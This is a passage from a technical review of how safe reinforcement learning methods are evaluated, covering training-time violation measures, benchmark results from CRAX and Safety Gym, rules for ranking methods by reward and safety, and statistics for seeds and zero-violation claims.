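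Part of that second difference may arise because TRPO-Lagrangian gathered 20 episodes per batch on this task and SAC-Lagrangian only one, and the largest of 20 values tends to be higher than a single value. The same bias can't explain CPO's result, because CPO scored lower than WCSAC even though it had ten episodes per batch and WCSAC had one. All these figures are averages over three seeds.

A robot can have a low EMCC and still be unsafe. On three of the four levels of the navigation task, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC late in training because it had learned to take the shortest route straight through the forbidden area. Its final episode cost was about 9, above the limit of 5, and it had the highest cost rate of the five methods. Eckel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reading EMCC alongside the cost curve.

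Belouadah and colleagues studied what happens after a method exceeds the cost threshold, d. Their method, CSPO, adds a correction to the Lagrangian update whenever cost is too high, and they measured its effect in three ways. They divided training into epochs of 20,000 steps and called an epoch safe if its average episode cost was at most d.

- **Violation frequency** is the share of epochs that were not safe, counted only after the first 30% of training.
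- **Time to safety** is the number of epochs between the start of a violation and the return to a safe epoch.
- **Reward preservation** is the return after the recovery divided by the return before it.

The runs lasted 10 million steps, or 500 epochs, so violation frequency leaves out the first 150 epochs. X's violation would have lasted 100 epochs and ended before the count began.

| Measure | X | Y |
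|---|---|---|
| Final average episode cost | 20 | 24 |
| Unsafe steps in training | 360,000 | 240,000 |
| Cost rate | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| Cumulative violation | 0.6 | 0 |
| Share of training within the threshold | 80% | 100% |
| Violation frequency after the first 30% | 0 | 0 |

There is a reasonable purpose behind the late start. Lagrangian methods tend to swing back and forth across the threshold, and a count that leaves out early learning shows whether a method has stopped doing so. But the paper's introduction describes violation frequency as capturing how often violations occur "throughout training", which the definition doesn't support. The omitted period may be where methods differ most. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method had fewer violations than the alternatives early in training and that the gap narrowed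 later. A late start would have hidden much of that method's advantage, just as it hides X's disadvantage. (Some clinical trials have a similar feature, a run-in period before the comparison begins.)

A method with a shorter time to safety can still have more violations. On a task where a robot presses buttons, CSPO took 3.7 epochs on average to recover and PPO-Lagrangian took 5.1, but CSPO had 104 violations and PPO-Lagrangian had 83. Across the nine tasks, CSPO recovered fastest on six and had the fewest violations on five. Fast recovery is more valuable when the danger grows with every further step, as it does with overheating, than when each violation begins with a crash.

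Reward preservation measures how much reward is lost to recovery and doesn't measure harm. It is also misleading when returns are negative. A robot whose return falls from −1 to −2 has a ratio of 2, which looks like an improvement. Negative returns do occur in practice, since a rival method finished one of the nine tasks with an average return of −1.36.

### Training results from CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues measured cumulative violation for four constrained methods on the easiest level of their eight tasks. They also measured learning speed using reward efficiency, which is a method's average return over all of training divided by the best final return that any of the constrained methods achieved on the task. A method that becomes good early scores close to 1, and one that improves only at the end scores lower.

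P3O, the method with the most wins in the final results, learned fastest on average. Its mean reward efficiency was 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PPOPID, the variant by Stooke and colleagues. But P3O also had the highest cumulative violation on every task where methods exceeded the threshold, except Point Circle. On Humanoid Velocity, where a two-legged robot has to walk without exceeding a speed limit, its average excess was larger than the threshold itself. A developer who trains in a simulator might gladly accept these violations in return for faster learning, but one who has to train on a real humanoid might not.

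A table of final results for Humanoid Velocity would also leave out violations during training. All four methods met the threshold at the end, but three had exceeded it earlier. The fourth, FOCOPS, barely learned the task. A robot that hardly walks is unlikely to exceed a speed limit, so staying under the threshold is not evidence that FOCOPS learns more safely.

The two Lagrangian methods differed more during training than at the end. PPOPID accumulated less violation than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either had any, as its designers intended. On two tasks, no method ever exceeded the threshold, not even plain PPO.

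### Which exposure to count

All these measures depend on exposure, the steps or episodes in which an unsafe event could have occurred and would have been counted. Authors usually count only one training run per seed, although developing a method takes much more training than that.

Some methods start from a policy that has already been trained. In one CRAX experiment, Tomilin and colleagues trained a robot with unconstrained PPO for half of the allowed steps and then handed its policy to a constrained method for the other half, which helped on the Pathway task. A count that began with the constrained method would omit the harm done in the unconstrained half. If the earlier training used the same kind of robot, its harm belongs in the total. If it took place in a simulator and only the later training used a real machine, a combined total would be misleading, and separate totals would be more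 useful.

Tuning raises a similar problem. Before the runs they publish, researchers try different learning rates, penalties and network sizes, and each trial is another training run. Suppose Y was steady only because its inventors had found the right settings in two earlier runs, each with as many unsafe steps as the final one. Y would have caused 720,000 unsafe steps in all, twice as many as X if X needed no tuning. In a simulator, this affects only the fairness of the comparison, but on a robot each tuning run also causes as much wear as the published one.

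Failed seeds should also count, since a robot that never learns the task can still do damage while trying. An average may hide differences between runs. On one level of the navigation task that Eckel and colleagues used, SAC-Lagrangian ignored the forbidden area in some runs and settled for a poorer position with no safety violations in others. Even if a developer keeps only the best of three such policies, all three training runs could have done harm.

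People and safety equipment also complicate the count, because they prevent some of the events that a study is supposed to measure. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) describes a system in which a robot teacher trains a humanoid in the real world, protecting it, detecting its failures and resetting it automatically. If such a system has few damaging falls, the result is due to the whole system, and the learning method might do much worse without the teacher. The present version can't support the weight of a full-size humanoid.

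*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends that evaluations record human resets, fixed fallback behaviour and interventions that stop an attempted action from reaching the robot. It points out that a robot can need fewer manual resets and still depend on a prepared workspace, a backup controller or corrections from an expert. An intervention isn't necessarily a harm, but it is a sign that the policy was about to do something someone thought unacceptable. Counting only accidents would make a robot look safer the more closely it was supervised.

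Backup controllers can also cause harm. *SafeExplorer* (2026) studies learning with a recovery controller that takes over when a simulated walking robot gets into trouble. When the controller was not good enough at catching the robot, training involved roughly three times as many falls as plain PPO and earned almost no reward. A paper that excluded the steps when the controller was in charge would miss these falls.

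### Whether harm in a simulator matters

Simulated collisions hurt nobody, so a team that trains in a simulator, freezes the policy and then installs it on a robot has no need to count those that happen during training. Y's better training record is of no use to that team, and X is preferable because its final cost is 20, compared with 24 for Y. Ray and colleagues themselves wrote that unsafe exploration is "usually not concerning" when all training takes place in a simulator.

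In 2019, they wanted researchers to count it anyway because they expected training to move into the real world, which includes things simulators can't reproduce, such as how people respond to an AI system. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, still describe reinforcement learning research as mostly based on simulation, so the shift has been slower than expected.

A better reason for counting is that simulated failures can help engineers anticipate real ones. *Robotic World Model* (2025) trains a robot inside a neural network's predictions of the world. During online learning, the policy exploited small errors in those predictions and collided more than 20 times on average. The researchers judged that this would harm real hardware, and that a large robot would also need a way to return to its starting position after each failure. Although nobody was hurt, the count was useful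 because it informed their decision to keep this stage of training in simulation.

It is much less certain how well such counts predict damage on a real robot. A CRAX run of 500 million steps would take 46 days of continuous movement for the Point robot and 289 days for the Spider, whereas Lupu and colleagues taught a small four-legged robot to walk from scratch in about an hour. An experimenter with a real robot would choose an algorithm that learns from far less experience, start from a better policy or add a backup controller, any of which would change the number of unsafe events. Counts from simulated training are therefore better evidence of which of two methods explores more cautiously under the same conditions than of how many accidents either would cause on a real robot.

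*SafeExplorer* counts falls during training, states that they were simulated, and leaves the test on a physical robot to future work. It claims that fewer falls would reduce the chance of hardware damage, and adds that the method does not replace emergency stops or human supervision. This is a fair way to present a simulated result. A paper that claims "safe exploration" needs safety figures from training, even if all the training was simulated, because the phrase refers to behaviour during learning. Those figures are optional if the paper claims only that the final policy is safe.

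### What robot studies record

Studies on physical robots show how many kinds of harm a simulator's cost signal omits. Lupu and colleagues designed their robot to survive the substantial wear that exploration causes, with 3D-printed parts that a researcher can replace. A version with plastic gears costs about $500 in parts instead of $2,200, but its motors wear out and overheat more easily. The reward depends only on how far the robot moves in the required direction, with no cost for wear or heat. Two learning algorithms that reached the same walking speed could therefore have the same score even if one had destroyed a motor.

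Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, kept a more complete record. They built a low-cost robot arm that moved a cube from a table to a tray and back, so that each task reset the other. For every attempt, software logged the time, total joint movement as a rough measure of wear, and the number of times a person had to help. In a ten-minute pilot session, the arm succeeded in 6 of 11 attempts and needed help once. Failed attempts took up 56% of the time the arm spent on its tasks.

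They then compared two rules for choosing the next attempt, over 51 minutes of robot time. One rule chose whichever task was possible, and the other asked for human help after two consecutive failures. The first rule succeeded in 79% of attempts and the second in 66%. Failures took up 27% of execution time under the first rule and 36% under the second, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The second rule also needed twice as many interventions per success. Most of the additional human time under that rule came from cubes the arm had knocked out of reach, and less of it came from the rule itself, so counting interventions alone would overstate the rule's effect.

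Telrandhe and Sharma also had to decide what counted as exposure. They stopped the session clock whenever a person was helping, logged that time separately, and excluded three earlier sessions in which the clock had kept running. They treated attempts shorter than two seconds as invalid and also disclosed that they set this limit after seeing two such attempts. They kept the arm's policies frozen throughout, so the study measures harm done during practice, not during learning. None of the robot studies described here compares two safe learning methods by the damage each did to a real machine during training.

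## Weighing safety against reward

After measuring each method's return and harm, researchers still need a rule for deciding which method did best. Papers use several rules, and the same results can produce a different winner under each.

### One table, several winners

Ray and colleagues' 2019 results for Safety Gym are a convenient worked example because the table is short and the researchers stated their ranking rules. The example illustrates the rules but doesn't show how well current methods perform. Ray and colleagues give every score as a fraction of PPO's, averaged over 18 environments.

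| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

Return and violation describe the final policy, while the cost rate covers all of training. Violation is the amount by which the policy's average episode cost exceeds 25, or zero if it doesn't, so a low cost in one environment can't offset an excess in another.

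The rule closest to the constrained problem is **threshold first, reward second**, which picks the method with the highest return among those that meet the threshold. Applied literally, it disqualifies all four methods, since none has a violation of exactly zero. Ray and colleagues accept an average "within noise of zero". Both Lagrangian methods meet that standard, and TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return of the two. CPO and PPO fail, and the rule doesn't rank one above the other.

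Under this rule, a small difference near the threshold of 25 can decide which method ranks higher. A robot that never moves and never touches a hazard outranks one that does the task perfectly at an average cost of 26. That ranking is right only if 25 is a real limit, such as the dose of radiation a component can survive.

**Dominance** avoids a sharp cutoff. Ray and colleagues use it to compare the return and cost rate of methods that roughly meet the threshold. TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return (0.331 against 0.24), but PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate (0.245 against 0.265), so neither dominates. TRPO-Lagrangian would dominate if harm were measured by violation, which counts only the final policy's excess over the threshold, instead of cost rate, which counts all harm during training.

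Whether one method dominates another also depends on the choice of tasks. Ray and colleagues recommend a subset of six environments to researchers with little computing power. On that subset TRPO-Lagrangian does dominate, with a return of 0.565 against 0.38 and a cost rate of 0.322 against 0.323. The formal rule counts the 0.001 difference in cost rate, although a difference that small over three seeds is not evidence that TRPO-Lagrangian is safer.

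### Counting wins

Benchmarks with many tasks often count how many tasks each method wins. In each of CRAX's 24 settings, Tomilin and colleagues give a win to the method with the highest return among those under the threshold. They report each method's wins next to the share of settings in which it was safe.

| Method | Safe settings | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |
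| PPOPID | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 |
| CRPO | 58% | 3 |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | 25% | 1 |
| PPO | 12% | 2 |

Tomilin and colleagues call P3O and FOCOPS the strongest methods. PPO-Lagrangian was the only one to meet the threshold in all 16 settings at the two harder levels, and it won none of them. P3O won six of those 16 and was unsafe in four.

A win count treats an unsafe result the same as a safe second place, since both score zero. It therefore favors methods that operate close to the safety limit and sometimes exceed it. It also ignores margins, so a method that comes a close second everywhere finishes with no wins. The count also depends on which other methods are included, because two near-identical methods will split wins that either would have had alone.

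Which column matters more depends on whether the user can test the trained policy before relying on it. An engineer who can test it thoroughly and discard it if it fails might start with P3O, because a failure wastes only a training run. An engineer who has to trust the method on a new task without such a test has better reason to choose PPO-Lagrangian. Either engineer can decide using the two columns, but not using a single total.

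### Adding the two scores together

Another approach combines return and harm in a weighted sum and avoids committing to one weight by trying many. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, used it on a benchmark of industrial planning problems, such as scheduling power stations and managing stocks. They first keep only the *Pareto-efficient* methods, those that no other method beats on both measures. They then rescale return R and violation C to run from 0 to 1 and calculate

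**S = αR − (1 − α)C**

for 101 values of α from 0 (only safety counts) to 1 (only reward counts). The method with the highest score for the most values of α is the best performer.

The Safety Gym scores for return and violation already lie between 0 and 1, so the formula applies directly. PPO-Lagrangian never has the highest score because TRPO-Lagrangian beats it on both. TRPO-Lagrangian scores highest for the 56 weights up to 0.55, CPO for the ten from 0.56 to 0.65, and PPO for the remaining 35. TRPO-Lagrangian therefore wins again, but PPO comes a clear second even though it takes no account of violations, because the grid counts all weights equally, including those that nobody responsible for safety would choose.

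Rescaling also means that adding one method can change how two others rank. Suppose method A has a return of 10 and a cost of 10, and method B has a return of 20 and a cost of 100. If the lowest value on each measure becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, A and B each win at 50 of the 101 weights and tie at the other. Adding method C, with a return of 30 and a cost of 1,000, shrinks the rescaled gap in cost between A and B from 1 to 0.09. A then wins at only 16 weights and B at 49, the most of the three, although the results for A and B are the same as before. Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling can shrink large differences in violation and so help methods with high rewards.

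The weighted sum also has no threshold. In their experiments, TRPO-Lagrangian was Pareto-efficient in seven environments but stayed within the cost budget of 25 in only five, so in at least two it was Pareto-efficient while over budget. Readers can see this because they publish both counts.

### Safety gained per unit of reward lost

A ratio looks like the natural way to express an exchange rate. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, present SafeQIL, which learns from human demonstrations when the robot can observe rewards but not costs. To choose the best method on each task, they compare each one with an unconstrained learner and divide the percentage fall in cost by the percentage fall in reward:

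**ratio = % cost reduction / % reward reduction**

A higher ratio is meant to indicate a more efficient way of becoming safe. Applied to Safety Gym's returns and cost rates, with PPO as the unconstrained learner, it gives:

- PPO-Lagrangian: 75.5 / 76.0 = 0.99
- TRPO-Lagrangian: 73.5 / 66.9 = 1.10
- CPO: 35.4 / 21.6 = 1.64

CPO scores best by a wide margin, although its violation is more than 20 times that of either Lagrangian method. It also leads when violation replaces cost rate in the calculation, at 1.88 against 1.47 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 1.28 for PPO-Lagrangian. This happens because the first reductions in cost tend to sacrifice little reward. A robot can avoid many hazards with small detours, and only the later reductions require it to give up much of the task. A method that stops reducing cost early therefore usually has the best average exchange rate.

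The ratio can also favor a method that is too cautious to do the task. In one of Papadopoulos and Vouros's experiments, with four times the usual number of demonstrations, SafeQIL had a return of 11.30 and a cost of 34.14, for a ratio of 0.52. Another method had a return of −7.08 and a cost of 6.64, and its ratio was higher, at 0.69, even though it was not doing the task at all. A method that has lost all its reward can still raise its ratio by cutting cost further.

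The ratio of cost reduction to reward reduction is misleading for a method that improves both reward and safety. A gain in reward is a negative reduction, so the ratio becomes negative and the method ranks below every method that lost reward. In Safety Gym's six-environment subset, for example, CPO had 102.1% of PPO's return and 67.7% of its cost rate, so its ratio is 32.3 / −2.1, or about −15. If CPO had lost 2.1% of the return instead of gaining it, the ratio would have been +15, and if return had not changed, the formula would have divided by zero. For a given gain in reward, a larger cost reduction also lowers the ratio, so doubling CPO's cost reduction would move its score from −15 to −31.

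Papadopoulos and Vouros treat the ratio as invalid when cost rises but give no rule for when reward rises. They didn't need one, because every method they compared lost reward. A paper that claims gains in both safety and reward can't use the ratio, so it has to report the change in reward and the change in harm separately. Separate figures are also clearer when reward falls.

### One threshold gives one point

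All these rules compare single results. A method trained with one threshold produces one pair of numbers, a cost and a return, and a different threshold would have produced another pair. The full description of a method is a curve that shows its return at each level of cost.

The best possible curve has a predictable shape. Suppose policy A has a cost of 10 and a return of 10, and policy B has a cost of 30 and a return of 20. An operator who tosses a coin before each episode to choose between them gets an average cost of 20 and an average return of 15. The best return at a cost of 20 is therefore at least 15. The same argument works for any two policies, so the curve never sags below a straight line between two of its points, and each equal increase in the threshold buys the same amount of extra return or less. (The coin toss satisfies only a limit on average cost. Half the episodes still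 run the more dangerous policy.)

Tomilin and colleagues found this pattern when they trained PPO-Lagrangian with thresholds of d = 15, 25 and 35. The method adapted to each threshold in all the environments, and tightening the threshold by ten lowered return substantially more than loosening it by ten raised it. They varied the threshold for this method only, so their results can't show whether a different threshold would change the ranking of the methods.

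The better method could easily change with the cost threshold, d. Suppose method A earns rewards of 12, 20 and 22 at thresholds of 15, 25 and 35, while B earns 15, 18 and 19. Testing only d = 25 would favor A, but a user who needs a threshold of 15 should choose B. When Spoor and colleagues compared update rules, the better rule did change with the threshold.

Two methods can also incur different costs under the same threshold. In another CRAX experiment, PPO-Lagrangian earned higher returns than SAC-Lagrangian on Point Goal and Ant Velocity, but it used most of the allowed cost of 25, while SAC-Lagrangian's costs were only 5.4 and 0.4. PPO-Lagrangian may be the better learner on those tasks, or it may only have taken more of the permitted risk. To find out, one could raise SAC-Lagrangian's threshold until the costs match and then compare the returns.

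A researcher can trace a similar curve by fixing the multiplier λ, the amount of reward subtracted per unit of cost, within each run and varying it between runs. In theory, the multiplier that solves the constrained problem equals the slope of the best curve at the threshold, which is the extra return gained per additional unit of permitted cost. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the same study, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained robots on four navigation tasks with a wide range of fixed multipliers and ten seeds. The multiplier that brought cost to 25 differed from task to task, and returns fell at larger values. A fixed penalty copied from one task to another is therefore likely to land on a poor part of the curve.

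Curves require more training runs, which used to be a serious objection, but CRAX weakens it, at least for simple simulators. Plain PPO completed 500 million steps on CRAX's robot-arm task in 13 minutes on one graphics processor, so ten seeds at each of five thresholds would take about 11 hours.

### Safer without losing performance

Many authors want to claim only that a method is safer and performs about as well. Non-inferiority trials make that claim precise. Suppose an established antibiotic damages some patients' hearing and a new one doesn't. Doctors might accept a slightly lower cure rate in return. Before the trial, the researchers state the largest drop in cure rate they would accept, the *non-inferiority margin*. Afterward, they calculate a confidence interval, the range of differences in cure rate that fits the data reasonably well. They conclude that the new drug is non-inferior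 only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

For a learning method, with M as the margin on return, the claim "safer without losing performance" becomes two conditions:

**lower end of the interval for (new return − old return) > −M**

**upper end of the interval for (new harm − old harm) < 0**

Suppose the old method reaches 33 goals per episode and users would tolerate a loss of three. New methods A and B each reach 32, but the interval for the difference from the old method runs from −2.5 to 0.5 for A and from −6 to 4 for B. Neither difference is significant, and many papers would describe both returns as "comparable". Only A satisfies the first condition, because its interval excludes losses greater than three. If the interval for the difference in return lies entirely above zero, a paper can also claim a gain.

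The margin should be based on what the loss means to a user, which a percentage of return often expresses badly. In CRAX's Humanoid Height task, where a two-legged robot walks under a low ceiling, the reward at each step is the forward speed plus 1, minus a small penalty for effort. Before that penalty, a robot walking at 0.5 metres per second earns 1,500 over 1,000 steps, and one walking at 0.4 earns 1,400. The slower robot's return is 7% lower, but its speed is 20% lower. This loss would be within a margin of 10% of return but would exceed a margin of 10% of speed.

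The old method also has to be good enough at the task to be worth matching. A drug trial could lead to the approval of a useless treatment if it allows the new drug to be worse than the old one by more than the old drug's advantage over a placebo. In Safety Gym, PPO-Lagrangian's average return over the six environments with the four-legged robot Doggo rounded to 0.0% of PPO's. A robot that stood still could match that return without crossing any hazards, so whoever trained it could truthfully claim greater safety than PPO-Lagrangian with no loss of reward.

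Small permitted losses also add up over a series of papers. If each of five new methods earns 5% less than the one before it and passes as non-inferior, the fifth earns 23% less than the original. Trial statisticians call this *biocreep*. Papers can guard against it by including an older, well-understood method in every comparison, as most safe-learning papers already do with PPO.

### When a double gain is believable

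A new method can earn a higher return than an old one while doing less harm only if the old method earned less than the highest return possible at its level of harm. Learning algorithms often fall far short of that maximum, so a claim to have improved both is not suspicious in itself.

Researchers can sometimes measure how far a learning method falls short of what is possible on a task. On a Safety-Gymnasium navigation task, Papadopoulos and Vouros report that SafeQIL had a return of 5.27 and a cost of 34.22 with the usual number of demonstrations. The person who provided the demonstrations, steering the same robot from a keyboard, averaged a return of 11.39 with a cost of zero. Ramanujam and colleagues used an optimisation program to calculate the best return that satisfies every constraint in their planning problems. In three of the eight cases they discuss in detail, no learning method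 came within 35% of that return while keeping its cost below 25. On tasks like these, a new method could plausibly improve both safety and reward.

It may have nothing to do with the safety technique, however. These are Ray and colleagues' scores for the six environments with the Point robot:

| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO | 1.436 | 0.975 | 0.967 |
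| CPO | 1.005 | 0.353 | 0.514 |

TRPO ignores cost, as PPO does, but it still beat PPO on all three measures because it was a better learner on these tasks. CPO, a constrained form of TRPO, earned slightly more return than PPO at about half the cost rate. It earned 30% less return than TRPO, which is an ordinary exchange of reward for safety. A convincing paper therefore includes results for its own method with the safety component switched off. If the method improves both reward and safety only when compared with a different learner, the difference between the learners is the more likely explanation.

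A method can also appear both safer and better because the test conditions put its competitors at a disadvantage. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reports much higher reward than competing methods, with very little cost. Its experiments used a cost threshold of 0, whereas earlier work had used 25. At 0, the Lagrangian methods became unstable and couldn't earn a reasonable reward. As explained earlier, a multiplier can't fall when the threshold is zero. The result is useful to someone who can't accept any violation, but it doesn't show that the new method would earn more than a Lagrangian method allowed a cost of 25.

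Poor settings can do similar damage. According to OmniSafe's documentation, a badly chosen starting value or step size for the multiplier leads to low reward or to violations. In CRAX, changing a more general setting, which limits the size of PPO's updates, raised the returns of three constrained methods on Point Push from between 25 and 34 to about 81. A new method that earned 60 would have looked much better than these three before the change but worse than them afterward.

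A claim that a method is both safer and better at its task is most believable when the same problem causes both failure and harm. A walking robot that falls stops making progress and may also break something, so learning to keep its balance improves both scores. For Lagrangian methods, Stooke and colleagues proposed that the shared cause is swings in the multiplier, which produce violations when it is too low and can produce needless caution when it is too high. They reported better performance and steadier costs after damping the swings. Zhang and colleagues make a related argument for a more general controller that includes the classical rule and Stooke and colleagues' rule as special cases. Because it includes them, this controller should at least match the simpler rules if its inventors tune it well, so a fair test needs equally careful tuning of those rules.

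Later evidence supports the argument only in part. In CRAX, Stooke and colleagues' method was safer than PPO-Lagrangian during training and earned slightly more at the end, but its final policies met the threshold less often. Spoor and colleagues found that it reduced the swings but needed careful tuning to perform consistently better. They also found that the classical rule, which adjusts the multiplier during training, outperformed the best fixed multiplier on two of the four tasks, and they attribute this to the different course that learning took. So how a method handles cost during training can affect how well the robot learns the task, even when the final threshold is the same.

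Authors can test whether damping the swings in cost explains both improvements. If it does, runs with steadier costs should also tend to have higher returns, and removing the damping from an otherwise identical method should remove both gains. If only the safety gain disappears, the extra reward came from something else.

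## Chance, rare events and reports of zero violations

The rules for weighing safety against reward treat each method's return and cost as known. Both are estimates, and another set of training runs would produce different ones. The uncertainty is often greatest for the worst events, because they are rare.

### Steps, episodes and runs

Safety results vary across steps, episodes and training runs. Steps within an episode are closely related, since a robot in a hazard at one step is probably still there at the next. Episodes of the same policy differ because the simulator rearranges the floor. Training runs differ because each seed produces a different policy, and some of these policies never learn the task.

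A 95% confidence interval for an average extends about two standard errors on either side of the average. The standard error is the standard deviation of the observations divided by the square root of their number, but only if the observations are independent. Treating related observations as independent makes the interval too narrow.

Treating steps as independent can make the interval far too narrow. Policy B from the earlier example spends one episode in 50 entirely in hazards and has a true average cost of 20. A test of 128 episodes, the number used in CRAX, contains 128,000 steps. If those steps were independent, the interval would be about 20 ± 0.8. But B's unsafe steps come in blocks of 1,000, so the test has only 128 independent observations, and the interval should be about 20 ± 24.

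That interval includes negative costs, which are impossible, so the simple formula is unreliable here too. Exact probabilities are more useful for seeing how much the same policy's result could vary by chance. About one test in 13 would contain no bad episode and have an average cost of zero. About one in four would contain at least four bad episodes and have an average above the threshold of 25.

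A claim about a learning method also has to allow for differences between runs. With S seeds and E test episodes for each, the uncertainty in the overall average is

**variance = V_run / S + V_episode / (S × E)**

where V_run is the variance between the true average costs of different runs' policies, and V_episode is the variance between episodes of one policy. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 between runs and 40 between episodes. Ten seeds with 128 episodes each then give a standard error of 3.4. A researcher who treated all 1,280 episodes as independent would calculate 1.2 and publish an interval about a third as wide as it should be. Quadrupling the episodes per run would reduce the true standard error only to 3.2, while doubling the number of runs would reduce it to 2.4. Extra episodes give a better description of the ten policies, but only extra runs show what an eleventh would be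 like.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

Ray and colleagues used three seeds in 2019, and *Benchmarks*, the results page for the safe-learning library FSRL, also averages over three. CRAX is fast enough that Tomilin and colleagues could test how reliable results from so few seeds are. They trained all eight of their methods with 20 seeds on the easiest level of all eight tasks, then measured how the confidence interval for the final score narrowed as they added seeds.

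The half-width of the 95% interval (the distance from the average to either end) was about 90% of the average with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Each further seed narrowed it only a little. If these percentages applied to a method with an average cost of 20, three seeds would give an interval from 12 to 28, which includes the threshold of 25. Five seeds would give 15.6 to 24.4, which just excludes it.

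The early fall is steep partly because two runs give hardly any information about how much runs vary. To compensate, the standard formula for small samples multiplies the standard error by 12.7 for two runs, 4.3 for three, 2.8 for five and 2.3 for ten.

On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs happened to give similar results, and the next 17 gave different ones. An experimenter who stopped at three would have had a result that looked precise and no sign that it wasn't, because the interval is calculated from those same three runs.

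Tomilin and colleagues chose ten seeds for their main results. That reduced the half-width to around 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle, but it remained around 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. They attribute the wide intervals on the hardest tasks to the agent occasionally failing to learn a useful policy.

Their percentages average over the eight methods and over both reward and cost, so they don't show how many seeds a safety comparison needs. It probably needs more than the average suggests, because costs can be extremely uneven. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) lists an average cost of 65.84 for P3O on one navigation task, with a standard deviation of 195.76. Because costs can't be negative, a standard deviation this large means that most of the results were low and at least one was above 500.

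Five seeds are also too few to detect occasional failures reliably. If one training run in ten produces a dangerous policy, there is a 59% chance that none of five runs will produce one. The chance is 35% with ten runs and 12% with 20.

### What zero events can rule out

A paper may report that its method caused no violations in testing. Surgeons made similar claims during a boom in endoscopic surgery, when they published series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. In response, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded readers in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that a complication missing from a finite series may still happen, and recommended calculating how common it could be.

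The calculation is short. Suppose an event has probability p in each of n independent trials. The probability that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a clean record unlikely, so the upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean record is only 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The bound is therefore close to 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Eypasch and colleagues recommend it for studies with more than 30 patients.

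| Test with no unsafe event | Exact bound | Rule of three | Claim it permits, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 episodes of one policy | 2.95% | 3% | At most about 3% of this policy's episodes contain an unsafe event |
| 128 episodes of one policy | 2.31% | 2.34% | At most about 2.3% of this policy's episodes contain an unsafe event |
| 10 training runs | 25.9% | 30% | At most about 26% of the method's runs produce a policy that fails the same test |

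Someone who plans to train a new policy with the method needs the bound for training runs. Ten clean runs are consistent with a method that fails in one training run out of four. Pooling episodes across runs is valid only if every run produces an equally safe policy. In that case, ten clean runs of 128 episodes give 1,280 clean episodes and a bound of 0.23%. But if a quarter of runs produced policies that were unsafe in every episode, ten clean runs would still happen about 6% of the time, even though the true share of unsafe episodes would be 25%.

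Counting steps creates the same problem. Policy B is unsafe on 2% of its steps but still has a 13% chance of completing 100 clean episodes. Those episodes would contain 100,000 clean steps, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.003% on the rate of unsafe steps. The true rate is more than 600 times that bound.

The bounds also depend on the confidence level. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, an article on small medical studies, recommends the exact formula partly because it works at any level. A developer who wants 99% confidence can replace 0.05 with 0.01 in the formula, which raises the bound after 100 clean episodes from 3% to 4.5%.

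Even a correct bound covers only events that the test could detect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who combine medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly investigators looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. A hundred episodes without a violation in Safety Gym's easier Goal task are no evidence that an agent avoids vases, because the cost signal there doesn't count them. Test episodes also provide little evidence about situations that rarely came up. If only 12 of 128 episodes included a narrow gap between hazards, zero failures in those 12 would give an upper bound of 22% on the failure rate for narrow gaps.

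Ruling out a violation rate of one in 10,000 episodes takes 29,956 episodes without a violation, or about 30,000 by the rule of three. At that rate, a fleet running 100,000 episodes a day would still have about ten violations daily. With 1,000 steps per episode, the test needs about 30 million steps. CRAX can simulate that many in about half a minute at its peak speed on the Point Goal task, while a real robot taking actions at the same rate as CRAX's Spider would need 17 days of continuous movement. A single violation during the test would raise the requirement to about 47,000 episodes.

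All of this applies to a single trained policy. Showing that fewer than 1% of *training runs* produce an unsafe policy takes 299 clean runs. Plain PPO needs 13 minutes per run on CRAX's robot-arm task, so 299 runs would take nearly three days on one graphics processor. Ruling out a rare failure of the training process therefore takes much more computation than ruling out a rare failure of a finished policy, but it is now feasible in a fast simulator.

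### Upper bounds are not estimates

An upper bound is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the data, and treating it as the likely rate leads to misleading comparisons. Suppose method A has no unsafe episodes in 100 and method B has one in 100. Someone who applies the rule of three to A but uses the observed rate for B would compare 3% with 1% and conclude that A is more dangerous. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers may mix calculations in this way, because the rule has no equally simple version for records that contain events. Using an exact calculation for both methods gives upper bounds of 3.0% for A and 4.7% for B. These results slightly favor A, but the evidence is far too weak to rank the methods.

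Adding the bounds for different hazards exaggerates the risk further. If a policy avoids five kinds of hazard in 100 episodes, the bound for each kind is 3%, and adding them gives 15%. But the bound on the chance that an episode has any hazard is also 3%, because none of the 100 episodes had one.

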